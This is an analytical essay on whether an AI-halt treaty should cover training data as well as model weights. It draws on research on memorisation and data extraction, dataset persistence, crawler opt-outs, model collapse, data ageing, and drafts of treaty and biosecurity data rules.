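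**Assembling the data takes longer.** There is less evidence for this than for the rest of the argument. The Allen Institute went from its last crawl to finished models in less than a year, including training. Some parts of a pipeline take very little compute to redo. *LinMix* (2026) describes several searches for good mixture proportions, each using a thousand or more tiny test models. The search that used the most compute took about 2,700 GPU-hours, or seven days on 16 chips, and the two that used the least took about 700 together. The developers tried the resulting mixes on models of at most 4 billion parameters, so a frontier company would want some larger tests too. How much of a private corpus a state could replace at all is a separate question, and the answer could easily change the estimate from six months to two months or to several years.

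Permitted AI models would shorten the work, though perhaps only modestly. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI help makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and researchers also have to wait for experiments. If half of a six-month data project were engineering, the same help would cut it to just under five months. These estimates are for a company using its current models. After a halt, a state might have only older or public models, or its agents might by then be much better at this kind of work.

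The case for treating data and weights alike is therefore strongest for a state with plenty of chips, no surviving weights, and a corpus it couldn't replace before or during the training run. A state that had lost its chips couldn't finish data preparation and training until it had new ones, and it would probably have years to gather text.

### What a few chips can do with weights

When chips are scarce, weights are far more valuable than data. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits in the memory of three H100s, or four with some working memory to spare. A mixture-of-experts model with the same number of active parameters might have a trillion in total, but at one byte per parameter it would still fit on 16 H100s.

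Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. At 40% of peak speed, 16 chips could process roughly 32,000 tokens a second. They would generate text much more slowly, because they would spend most of the time fetching weights from memory. Even at 3,200 tokens a second, they could serve about 100 users at once. The same chips would take 45 years to train the model from the stored corpus.

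If inspectors had found every large cluster in a country, a secret project there could do almost nothing with a hidden corpus, but it could run a hidden copy of the weights on a few machines in an office. The weights are also easier to hide, since the 15-trillion-token corpus takes up about 300 times as much space as the 200-gigabyte weights file. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model. They argue that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control the use of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures.

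A small cluster that runs a hundred conversations at a time would not give a state back everything it had given up. To run AI assistants for a whole economy, or thousands of automated researchers, the state would need thousands of chips, which it could also use for training. Whether the small cluster matters depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A few copies of a model might be enough to help someone design a virus, but they would probably contribute much less to building a stronger successor, which also requires chips for experiments.

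An agreement that required states to delete training data but not weights would still let them rebuild by the faster route. If it covered only weights, a state would have to assemble a large cluster before it regained anything, and a large cluster is much easier to find than a hard drive.

### How much text the weights contain

Weights also preserve some of the data, because a model memorises part of its training text. If a model memorised most of that text, a company that kept the weights could recover most of the corpus from them, and deleting the corpus would be pointless.

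Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can hold. They treated memorisation as compression. The more probable a model finds a passage, the fewer bits it takes to encode the passage with that model's help. The bits memorised are the saving compared with a reference model that has learned the general patterns of such text:

bits memorised = log₂ (probability under the model ÷ probability under the reference)

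with negative results counting as zero. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 2^100 and the trained model gives it 1 in 2^20, the trained model has memorised 80 bits.

In a test of how much a model can memorize, models trained on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. These models had up to about 7 million parameters. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. Other work puts the capacity for facts at about 2 bits per parameter, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026).

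If much larger models store as much per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters could hold 45 gigabytes. The 15-trillion-token corpus takes up perhaps 23 terabytes when compressed, so the model could hold at most about 0.2% of it. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters in total could hold up to about 2%. Real models probably memorise less, because general patterns take up part of their capacity. In the experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they were full, then began to replace them with more general patterns.

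### Getting memorised text back

Researchers usually test recovery by giving a model the start of a training document and checking whether it continues the text correctly. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, did this with Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model and could check the results against its entire pretraining corpus. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents and had it write ten continuations for each.

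The model reproduced the true next 50 tokens in 1.3% of its attempts. The rate depended on how often the passage occurred in the corpus:

| Copies in the corpus | Attempts that reproduced the next 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2–9 | 0.9% |
| 10 or more | 2.8% |

The figure for single copies comes from only 86 documents, but it fits with other research in which repeated text is the easiest to recover. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports earlier estimates that models memorise 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

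A company that had deleted its corpus would no longer have the openings of its documents to use as prompts. It would have to let the model write freely and hope that it reproduced text from the corpus. When Barmina and colleagues gave Olmo 3 no prompt, 41% of its outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus. However, 72 of the 100 matching outputs they examined were coding exercises or other code, and only about 1% of the longest matching passages occurred just once in the corpus. Text that exists in many copies is the easiest to find again on the web. The company would recover very little of the private or licensed material that it couldn't replace.

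Collecting text this way would also take a lot of compute. Generating 15 trillion tokens with the 100-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the compute used to train it, and chips run less efficiently during generation than during training. The company would then have to separate real passages from invented ones without the originals for comparison.

A model's weights can contain nearly complete copies of some famous books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. For passages starting every ten characters, they calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.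 Most models had not memorised most of the books. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, though a company could easily get both books without a model. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

Weights can also contain text that nobody could extract in practice. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of training passages with those of similar passages the model had never seen, because a good model can predict short phrases without having memorised them. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 reproduced ten-token endings from unseen articles about 24% as often as endings from articles in its training data. Longer passages from books are so unlikely to be matched exactly by chance that, with Llama 3.1,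 a probability as low as 10^-27 could be evidence of memorisation. Someone with the book can calculate that probability in a single pass through the model, but generating the passage without the book would take around 10^27 attempts, and nobody would recognise the right one.

### Recovering post-training data

Post-training data are easier to recover. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn. Models are first trained on this marker in post-training, so they tend to follow it with text resembling a post-training example, including both the question and the answer. Many outputs had the same content as a real example but different numbers or wording. Comparing by meaning found at least ten times as many of these as searching for matching text.

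They then trained a fresh 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original data.

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| Following exact instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

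The extracted data were about as good except in harder mathematics and in following instructions, where the difference was large. In a similar test with reinforcement learning, 57,000 extracted questions gave a Qwen model most of the improvement that the original 57,000 had. Barbero and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 to clean the extracted examples in both tests, so the results depend partly on a second, stronger model. The method requires control over the markers, which the owner of the weights has but users of a closed model normally lack.

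However, the questions are only part of a training environment. A model can write out a mathematics problem and its answer, but a software task also needs the faulty program, a system to run it and the tests. None of these experiments recovered components of that kind, and the most expensive environments, such as faithful copies of workplace products, would be the hardest to recover.

If a company had also kept the weights from before post-training, it could search public text for substitutes for the missing data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, calculated how training on each candidate text would change the earlier weights. They chose a set of texts that would push those weights towards the later ones, and used the finished model to supply any labels. A small model trained on the chosen texts sorted 80% of news stories correctly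 into four topics, compared with 66% for random texts and 88% for the real data. The chosen texts were a much poorer substitute on a harder task, sorting entries into 14 categories, where the figures were 60%, 40% and 88%.

Weights may even reveal the proportions of a training mix. *WARP* (2026) estimated them with an average error of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for the smallest GPT-2, both tiny, old models. An estimate that is off by 10 points would be of little use for a source such as program code, which made up only 7% of Olmo 3's mix. A company that wanted to recover its proportions would probably do better to spend a week on new test runs.

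## Whether deleted data could be replaced

Keeping a dataset shortens rebuilding only by the time it would take to replace the data. Some data could be replaced in a few days. Other data has no true replacement, so a company would have to give its model the same ability another way. The table lists a company's data stores roughly from easiest to hardest to replace.

| Store | Where a replacement could come from | Main obstacle |
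|---|---|---|
| Public web crawls | Common Crawl and the corpora that others have made from it | Download time |
| Scanned books and licensed text | Libraries, bookshops and the publishers' own copies | Labour and copyright |
| Answers written by experts | The same kinds of experts | Money and recruiting |
| Private crawls | A new crawl | Pages that have vanished or closed to crawlers |
| Users' conversations | New conversations with permitted models | Nobody can talk to the deleted model |
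| Training environments | Public collections and new building work | Loopholes that only a strong model finds |
| Outputs of a deleted model | Outputs of weaker models, or a repeat of the reinforcement learning | The model no longer exists |

### What anyone can download

A company that deleted its private copy of Common Crawl could quickly replace it. At 10 gigabits a second, it could download the extracted text of every snapshot before 2023, about 370 terabytes, in three and a half days. Downloading a full set of 104 raw crawls would take nine days at 100 gigabits a second.

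An agreement would therefore have to deal with the archive itself, and publishers have already had difficulty getting articles removed from it. In June 2026 a trade body for American digital publishers demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' articles and remove the ones it had (Tobitt 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Common Crawl had earlier agreed to remove articles from *The New York Times*, but *The Atlantic* found in November 2025 that they were still available. The foundation's director wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta 2025) that editing a published archive file would break its integrity, so the foundation leaves unwanted sites out of later crawls and hides their old pages from its search tools. According to PPC Land, storage logs show that nobody has modified a content file in the archive since 2016.

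Hiding the pages has also made the archive look smaller than it is. PPC Land describes a search tool that reported no captures of nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain articles from the site. The tool was similarly wrong about more than 1,000 other domains. An inspector who relied on it would conclude that the material was gone.

The technical obstacle applies to removing single pages. Common Crawl could still delete whole snapshots if a government ordered it to, but copies elsewhere would remain. AI companies have used the archive for years, and the text that Li's team extracted for DataComp-LM is itself a public dataset.

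Hugging Face hosts a much more varied collection. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on the site for passwords and access keys. The datasets totaled 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files, about 127 times the size of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Much of that is probably images, video and repeated copies, so it doesn't amount to 127 such corpora. Ayrey also found an example of how copies spread. Someone had pasted an access key into a chatbot, the conversation was included in the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the key appeared in about 18 mirrors of that collection.

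### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Several owners have tried to withdraw datasets they had published. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) followed two collections of images of people that their creators took down in April 2019 after criticism of how the images were gathered. For each collection, the researchers read a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited it or something derived from it.

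| What remained | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | On two public archives | Not found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Public repositories with models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

If the samples are typical, researchers used the two collections or their derivatives roughly 270 and 370 times in the year after the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues couldn't find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but people kept using cropped or relabelled versions of it. A rule that named only the original would not have covered those versions.

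Use of a withdrawn dataset can decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four projects on GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier count. The search was simple and could easily have missed some. In any case, researchers may stop using a dataset because they have something better, so a negotiator can't infer from a decline in use whether copies survive.

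LAION-5B was a list of 5 billion image links with captions. Its makers took it down in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and issued a cleaned version in August 2024. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that by then developers had trained Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen on parts of it. The makers of CommonPool, another collection, say it overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both draw on Common Crawl.

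Nobody threatened the holders of copies with a penalty in any of these cases, and the creators of the two face collections never clearly told people to stop. States could enforce a ban much more strictly. But a secret project needs only one copy of a dataset, and if the dataset was once public, neither government could be confident that the other had no copy left.

### Books, conversations and paid work

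Books seem to improve a model more than their share of the training text would suggest. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed one kind of text at a time from the Pile and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. Removing books, about 7% of the text, lowered the average score on 27 sets of questions by 2.7 points. Removing the Common Crawl pages, 27% of the text, lowered it by 4.8. Removing the academic papers made almost no difference, though few of the questions required more scientific rigour than Wikipedia offers.

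A company that had deleted its book scans could buy or borrow the books and scan them again. This takes labour but little ingenuity, and many people can do it at once. Copyright might take longer to deal with, unless a government that wanted to move quickly waived it. Licensed articles are even easier to replace, because the publisher keeps the originals and can sell access again.

User conversations are harder to judge. The roughly one million in LMSYS-Chat-1M are public, and a halt along the lines of MIRI's draft would let companies keep running their existing models, so they would collect new conversations every day. But they couldn't replace the records of what people asked the deleted models to do. Users give stronger models longer and more difficult tasks, and a company rebuilding such a model could use those records to decide what to train it for.

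The experts who wrote worked answers for the old model, or others in their professions, could write new ones. To replace the training environments, a company could start with the 365,000 public tasks that Prime Intellect has collected and build more from public code. But it could close many of the loopholes in the new tasks only late in the rebuilding, when it again had a model good enough to exploit them.

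### Sites closing to crawlers

Private crawls become harder to replace when websites block crawlers. Site owners usually do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may not fetch their pages. Compliance is voluntary, though Common Crawl and the large search engines generally comply.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) traced the robots.txt files of the websites behind three public training corpora back to 2016. It counted a site as closed if the file completely barred at least one of several AI developers or web archives. Between mid-2023 and April 2024, the share of text from closed sites rose from about 1% to between 5% and 7% in the corpora, and from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among their largest sources. Terms of service were stricter, and restricted crawling of 45% of the text in C4, one of the three corpora.

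Later surveys cover different sites and count different things, so their figures don't form a trend. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the million most visited sites, and *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compares reputable news sites with misinformation sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers 3.4 million sites in Germany and four central European countries, crawled in October 2026.

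| Sites | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thousand most visited, 2025 | Block OpenAI's training crawler | 25.2% |
| Million most visited, 2025 | Block OpenAI's training crawler | 10.6% |
| Million most visited, 2025 | Block Common Crawl | 9.5% |
| Reputable news sites | Block at least one AI crawler | 60% |
| Misinformation sites | Block at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |
| Sites in five countries, 2026 | Opt out of AI training | 0.7–3.8% |

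Popular sites and news publishers account for much of the closure to crawlers, and the ordinary web is still mostly open. A new crawl that respected opt-outs would contain less journalism than an old one and a higher proportion of misinformation. The true opt-out rate is somewhat higher than the last row suggests, because Lawenda took the addresses from Common Crawl, which has no pages from sites that keep its crawler out. A random sample of all registered Slovak addresses showed that such lists miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

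The web could also close to crawlers quickly. Lawenda found that platforms and hosting companies had set between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country, by adding them to their customers' files by default. A handful of such companies could block crawlers from a large part of a country's web in a week.

These restrictions apply only to future crawling. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found that many sites in CommonPool now block Common Crawl's crawler, and their owners apparently decided to block it after it had collected their pages. Anyone with the old snapshots still has those pages.

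A state that had decided to rebuild frontier AI might ignore robots.txt, but technical blocks would be harder to get around. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. A government could order domestic sites to hand over their text, but it would have less power over foreign ones. As more sites restrict crawling, old private crawls therefore become more valuable mainly to companies that obey the rules and to governments that want foreign text.

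### Pages written by AI

A new crawl would also contain more model-written text than an older one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots, that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by a model, compared with almost none before 2022. The share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year, nearly twice as fast as in 2023 and 2024. At that rate it would pass half by the end of 2029.

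The Pew Research Center project *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, but on over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. Pew counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' errors, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' estimates.

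Two studies found that AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues put it at 11.6% on the few hundred domains that other important sites link to most, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as small business and personal sites. Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 1% of pages from American universities and government bodies. A developer who wanted mostly human text could therefore still find plenty by choosing sites carefully.

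### Model collapse

The worry about AI-written text comes from experiments in which each model was trained on the previous one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) started with a 125-million-parameter model and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write a continuation of every block, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more church architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

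The cause is partly simple arithmetic. Suppose a fact appears in a fraction *q* of the passages a model writes, and the next model trains on *M* of them. The chance that the fact is missing altogether is

(1 − q)^M

If a model states a fact in one of every million passages it generates, on average, a training set of a million such passages has a 37% chance of omitting that fact. A new model trained only on that set can't recover it. When this process is repeated, rare material disappears first and the text becomes more uniform, an effect Shumailov and colleagues call model collapse.

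In another version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reached a stronger conclusion. Models keep getting worse if each generation's text replaces the earlier data, but the error levels off at a fairly low value if the new text is added to the earlier data.

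Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight different definitions of it. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers throw away all their old data after every training round, which no company does. They point out that even in the Wikipedia experiment without original data, the error rose at first and then settled at 12.5 to 50% above the first model's. But they take the loss of rare material seriously.

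*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is less reassuring. In its mathematical model, mixing real and synthetic text does some lasting harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and the harm can be greater in larger models. Its main comparison holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. Developers who add synthetic text to a full set of real text are in a better position. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that a steady supply of new real data also prevents collapse if the new data has enough weight in training.

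An agreement that made companies delete their old data would create conditions closer to those in which models collapse. Deletion alone would not cause a collapse, because the companies could download Common Crawl's older snapshots, from before the spread of AI writing, and mix them with new pages. A private corpus has a clear advantage only for material that is both recent and absent from public archives, such as licensed journalism from 2024 or human conversations that were never on the web.

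### How quickly old data go out of date

Stored data also lose value with time. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then tested them on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers from different years. Each year between the corpus and the test lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even after they fine-tuned the models on examples of each task from the same period as the test. A little fine-tuning on up-to-date data therefore doesn't fully make up for an old corpus.

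Out-of-date fine-tuning examples lowered scores by 2.8 points a year, about seven times the effect of an out-of-date pretraining corpus. Luu and colleagues (2021) had found in *Time Waits for No One!* that more pretraining on recent text was no substitute for up-to-date examples. If both effects grew linearly for ten years, an old corpus would lower scores by 4 points and old examples by 28. The tasks included sorting news stories by publisher and tweets by political affiliation, which change more than most, so the 28-point figure is probably too high for something like mathematics.

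*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, gives a better idea of how much less useful a corpus becomes as it ages. It divided Common Crawl into 114 snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024 and trained 3-billion-parameter models on them in order. It then measured how well the models predicted text from different dates, relative to a model trained on the whole period. The table compares results on text newer than a model's training data with results on text of about the same date. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model treats as equally likely to come next, so an increase means worse predictions.

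| Text | Change in perplexity on newer text |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library released in 2016 | +19% |
| Answers on Stack Overflow, a programming forum | +10% |
| Wikipedia passages whose facts had changed | +5% |
| Wikipedia passages whose facts had not changed | +3% |
| Documentation for NumPy, an older mathematical library | about 0 |
| Answers on a mathematics forum | −2% |

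The losses are larger in subjects that change faster. A model has no information about software created after its corpus ended, but mathematics from 2013 is still correct. Crawls from before 2016 were the most useful for the mathematics forum.

Training on older data lowered general ability only slightly. On 22 tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge, a model trained only on the May 2013 snapshot scored 48.5%, and one trained on data from the whole period to July 2024 scored 50.6%. The second model was also trained on twice as many tokens, so the age of the data accounts for only part of the 2.1-point difference. A model rebuilt from an old corpus would therefore be about as capable in general, but would not know about recent events and tools.

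A model trained on an old stored corpus can be brought up to date with fairly little computation. Li, Armandpour and colleagues kept training a model month by month, taking half of each month's tokens from the new web snapshot and half from older ones. It predicted web text about as well as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. A state could do the same with a stored corpus and a few recent crawls. Without the old text, models lost much of what they had learned from earlier snapshots, which is another reason to keep it.

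These results come from small models and may not hold for frontier models. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues found that training on old data hardly reduced the performance of a model with 20 million parameters but clearly reduced that of one with 1.5 billion. If the trend continues, a frontier model would lose more performance from an old corpus than the 3-billion-parameter models did.

### What would be hardest to replace after ten years

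Suppose two countries deleted their strongest models and all the related data, and the halt lasted ten years. Web text from before the halt would probably be the easiest data to replace. It would still be in Common Crawl, or in someone's copy if publishers had forced the archive to close. Books would still be available, and a decade of conversations with permitted models would have accumulated.

Losing private crawls from the years just before the halt would be more serious. Some of those pages would have vanished from the web, others would be closed to crawlers, and Common Crawl would have missed many of them. The replacement corpus would be somewhat worse, but a state with plenty of chips could compensate by training longer.

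The record of experiments would be harder to replace than the text. Soon after a halt, the researchers who ran the experiments could write down much of what they remembered. Ten years later, many would have retired or changed fields, and a new team would have to repeat the experiments.

Training environments would be difficult to rebuild for the same reason, but a stored set would also have become outdated. A copy of a 2026 office program would be of limited use if offices had switched to different software. Tasks in mathematics or basic programming, and the tests that check them, would stay useful much longer.

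Saved outputs of the deleted models would be the hardest to replace. If the agreement had worked, nobody would have a model of that level to produce more, and the public models would still be weaker. Reasoning traces on mathematics and much of science would be only slightly out of date, so a ten-year-old collection could be nearly as useful as a new one. A state without such a collection would have to repeat the reinforcement learning, which could take years on a small hidden cluster.

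## How a limit on datasets could be defined

An agreement to limit stored data would need a definition that a company or an inspector could apply to a particular file. The definition would have to cover the data that is hardest to replace, such as the saved reasoning of a deleted model, without requiring libraries to delete their web archives.

### What MIRI's draft treaty covers

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed wording so far. It defines "methods used to create frontier models" to include data curation and data generation. The effect of this definition depends on the version of the treaty. The version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same definition in *Article II*, and its *Article VIII* restricts research into any improvement to those methods that would make models more capable or AI development more efficient. Under that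 version, designing a better filter for web data during the halt would be restricted research.

In the November 2025 version, the article on research doesn't use the defined term. Its restrictions cover improvements to training methods that would "significantly" raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or "dramatically" reduce the computation they need. A better data filter might qualify, but a company could argue that its filter was only a small improvement. Neither version's research ban stops a company from keeping a corpus it finished before the agreement.

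The draft is stricter about data that a developer wants to use. Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, a party must report all the training code and data. Inspectors get supervised access and can refuse the run if the access is inadequate, but they may not remove data or storage devices. The website's *Article IV* also gives inspectors supervised access, though it doesn't list the data among the contents of the report. A company therefore couldn't openly train a large model on a secret corpus, but it wouldn't have to report anything about a run below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough compute to train on saved reasoning traces.

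Nothing in the four appendices of the November version requires a state to declare or delete a dataset it already holds. Parties must register their chip clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers, and update the register every 90 days, but there is no register of data. An appendix on how the two countries could build up to the treaty suggests yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose, abilities, hardware and data centres, but not its weights or algorithms.

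The article on withdrawal comes closest to imposing a duty to delete data. It requires a state that leaves to surrender or disable its chip clusters and its "ASI-enabling assets", meaning assets that could help it build artificial superintelligence. The draft doesn't define these assets, and its only example is equipment for making chips. A negotiator could argue that a frontier corpus also qualifies. But the duty would begin only after the state announced its withdrawal, and by then it could have made many copies of the corpus.

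### Five test cases

A definition is easier to judge if one tries it on particular collections:

- a national library's web archive, with 500 terabytes of old pages
- a search company's index, which contains a recent copy of much of the web and a quality score for each page
- an insurer's logs of ten million customer conversations with an assistant that ran on a frontier model before the halt
- 1,000 reasoning examples that a deleted frontier model wrote
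- a filter model, the small program that a developer trained to pick out good web pages

A good rule would cover the reasoning examples and the filter model, which can save a rebuilding state a lot of work for their size. It would exempt the library and the insurer. The search index is harder to classify because it would be a very good substitute for a private crawl, but a search engine can't work without it. An agreement could therefore at most require the company to declare the index and restrict its use.

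The table shows what five possible definitions would cover. The details of each, such as the figure of one trillion tokens, are only examples.

| Definition | Web archive | Search index | Chat logs | Reasoning examples | Filter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: more than 1 trillion tokens | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Source: web pages, books and users' conversations | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
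| Subject matter: virology and AI research | in part | in part | no | no | no |
| Origin: written by a model above the agreed ceiling | in part | in part | in part | yes | no |
| Function: made for training frontier models | no | no | no | yes | yes |

### Size

Scher and colleagues point out that numerical limits are common in arms control because they prevent arguments over wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A limit of one trillion tokens, or about four terabytes of text, would cover any corpus large enough for frontier pretraining.

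A limit based on dataset size would cover libraries and search companies but miss small datasets. A thousand reasoning examples of 5,000 tokens each take up about 20 megabytes, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is three million times larger. A limit low enough to include those examples would also cover almost every laptop.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) points out that several laws and policy papers on AI mention "large" amounts of data without giving a number, which leaves companies room to claim that they are exempt. The unit of data is also unclear, because different programs split the same text into different numbers of tokens. An agreement could solve this by counting characters, but a limit on characters would still treat a million characters of spam the same as a million characters of expert reasoning.

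The United States has dealt with a similar problem in personal data by setting a separate threshold for each kind of data. The Department of Justice's rule on bulk sensitive data, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), restricts transfers to people and companies linked to six "countries of concern". CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule* lists them as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and was still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, in July 2026.

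| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face or retina scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Personal identifiers, such as names with social security numbers | 100,000 people |

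Most of these figures appear in the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The figure for financial records comes from Occidental College's *DOJ Sensitive Data Rule*, and the figure for identifiers comes from *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* by the law firm Constangy.

Some of the drafting would also work well for training data. The rule adds up all transfers between the same two parties over 12 months, so a seller can't avoid it by sending a large file in pieces. Occidental College notes that the rule also applies to encrypted or anonymised data. An agreement on training data would need a similar clause for compressed or reworded text.

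The thresholds themselves are harder to apply to training data. They are numbers of people, and a leak of 10,000 health records is roughly ten times as harmful as a leak of 1,000. General text has no unit that corresponds to harm in this way. An agreement could also set separate thresholds for different kinds of data, with perhaps a trillion tokens for web text and a few thousand for a frontier model's reasoning. But an inspector would then have to classify each file before counting anything, so the definition would no longer depend mainly on size.

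The American rule is also less demanding than a limit on retained data would be, because it governs only transfers. An American company may keep any number of its own customers' records. A transfer involves two parties and often a payment or a contract, so it leaves more evidence for investigators than a file a company keeps.

### Source

A definition by source would list where training text comes from, such as web crawls, books and users' conversations. It would cover most pretraining data, but it would also wrongly cover the library, the search company and the insurer, and it would miss the reasoning examples and the filter model.

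A narrower limit would work better. It could apply only to text that the public can't obtain, such as private crawls, licensed articles and conversations with a company's own models. Copies of Common Crawl would be exempt because anyone can download them again. The limit would then cover roughly the part of a corpus that gives its owner an advantage. The insurer's logs would still count unless the agreement exempted them by name.

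Even this version depends on knowing where each document came from. The same newspaper article can appear word for word in Common Crawl, in a package that an AI company licensed, and in the publisher's own archive. Developers routinely merge datasets from several places. Gupta and colleagues recommend standard records of provenance, which would help with honest companies, but a company that wanted to keep its licensed text could delete the records and describe the text as part of an old public crawl. An inspector would have to look for each document in the public archives, and failing to find it would prove little, because public copies can disappear.

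### Subject matter

Governments have long controlled information by subject. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which restricts all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them, unless the government releases it. The restriction covers even information that a private person works out independently. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether such a law is constitutional.

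The most developed proposal of this kind for AI covers data on viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
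| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would usually have to send their programs to a secure facility that holds the data. The great majority of biological data would stay at level 0. The levels have no numerical thresholds yet. Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent board to set them, along with the exact virus families and types of data.

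There is some evidence that these data matter. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral proteins out of its training data, and it did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Several members of Bloomfield's team later trained another model, Evo 2, on human virus sequences that its developers had left out, and it became better at predicting such sequences. More than 100 researchers endorsed controls of this general kind at a conference in 2025. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) followed as a companion article in *Science*.

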